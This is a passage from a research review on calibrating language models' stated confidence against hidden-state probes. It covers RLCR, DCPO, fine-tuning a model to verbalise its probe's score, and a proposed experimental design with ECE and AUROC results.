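Later methods vary the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning. DCPO, which Fan and colleagues compare with RLCR, rewards the answer and the confidence separately. Its confidence target combines whether this answer was right with how many of the model's other attempts at the question were right.

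*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR substantially improved calibration on both familiar and new datasets and beat separate classifiers trained to score answers afterwards. Fan and colleagues' results on mathematics are less encouraging for larger models. The table shows the ECE from one run at each size.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, correct answers rewarded only | 0.391 | 0.221 | 0.174 |
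| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.145 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| Stated confidence, DCPO | 0.203 | 0.220 | 0.222 |
| Trained readout | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.094 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the readout's calibration advantage widens with size. It widens against RLCR (from 0.030 to 0.073) and DCPO (from 0.088 to 0.128) but narrows against ordinary training (from 0.276 to 0.080). RLCR lowered the ECE by 0.246 at 1.7B but by only 0.007 at 8B, where there was less overconfidence to correct. It helped more when 8B models trained on code were tested on a new subject, maths, where their average ECE was 0.170 with RLCR and 0.335 with ordinary training.

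Part of the readout's advantage comes from how a model writes a number. A written confidence is one random draw from several numbers the model could have produced. If those numbers have an average q̄ and a variance v, the expected squared distance from any target t is

(q̄ − t)² + v

The variance adds error even when the average is right, so Fan and colleagues calculated an average confidence from the digit probabilities instead of using the number the model wrote. This raised AUROC for every training method at every size, for example from 0.820 to 0.886 for the 8B model with ordinary training. Some of the self-knowledge that looks hidden is therefore present in the digit probabilities and lost only when the model picks a digit.

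A more direct approach is to teach a model to state its own probe's score. Xi and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Have the model answer each trivia question 20 times, with reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. Score every response with the probe.
3. Replace the confidence in the text with the probe's score, and discard responses whose wording no longer fits the number.
4. Fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited responses.

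In one example, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 0.665, so the edited response gave 66 instead.

After this training, the model's ECE on the three unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The probe's ECE was 0.056, so the method closed 88% of the gap. AUROC also rose from 0.715 to 0.783, which no rescaling could have achieved. Fine-tuning without step 3 left the ECE at 0.522. With the full method, users get most of the probe's calibration without access to hidden states.

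Training on the model's actual success rate for each question worked less well, with an ECE of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to state the probe's score because that score depends on information in its hidden states. Success rates also vary for reasons those states don't reflect, and the model can only memorise that part of the variation.

A model trained in this way also inherits the probe's weaknesses. When the original model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67, and the trained model's confidence also stayed high. The method may also be hard to reproduce with other signals. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state how consistent its answers were, but the preregistered experiment failed. A variant devised afterwards did better.

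Probes are still useful after a model has been trained for calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* applied the DCPO recipe to Qwen3-8B and tested it on competition mathematics. The probe was still better at picking out wrong answers after the training, though its AUROC lead over the best signal from the output fell from 0.143 to 0.064. The trained model's rescaled stated confidence was a slightly better source of probabilities, with an ECE of 0.125 against the probe's 0.143.

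### A fair experiment

No study so far has compared the two channels with equal supervision across a whole family of models. Such an experiment would need the following:

1. **One family with at least five sizes.** Pairs of neighbouring models gave wildly different slopes for truth probes, so two sizes aren't enough. The base and post-trained versions need separate analyses.
2. **The same event to predict.** Both signals should concern the model's own answer to the same question, at the same moment. A percentage given before answering belongs with a question-only probe, and one given afterwards with an answer probe.
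3. **The same labels.** If the probe gets 1,000 labelled questions, stated confidence should get them too, first as examples in the prompt or as data for a rescaling curve, and then as data for fine-tuning. Repeating the comparison with no labels, a few dozen and several thousand would show how much of the gap is due to training.
4. **Several prompts.** Most benchmarks ask for confidence with a single wording, as *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and a larger model may simply cope better with an awkward one. The average over the possible numbers should appear alongside the number the model writes.
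5. **New subjects.** Rescaled confidence matched the probe on trivia and fell far behind elsewhere, so a test on familiar questions alone would miss the main difference.
6. **Equal shares of right and wrong answers.** Otherwise a larger model's ECE can fall just because its accuracy has risen.

The test sets would have to be large. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, so a gain as small as the probe's 0.03 between the two Llama models would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

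Probe scores and stated confidence may also measure different things, rather than the same thing more or less accurately. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), users asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question again or disputed its answer. Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy did not. A probe fitted to the first answers gave higher scores both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. The probe's pattern held on new questions in only some of the models Tran tested, but it is a reason to compare each signal with correctness rather than with the other signal.

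The meaning of the gap between stated confidence and the probe would depend on how much supervision it took to close it. If a few examples in the prompt were enough, the gap would mainly reflect how people ask. If it took fine-tuning, the model would have the information but would not normally express it. If the probe still did better on new subjects with equal labels, and its lead grew with model size, larger models would have more self-knowledge that even training can't bring into their answers.
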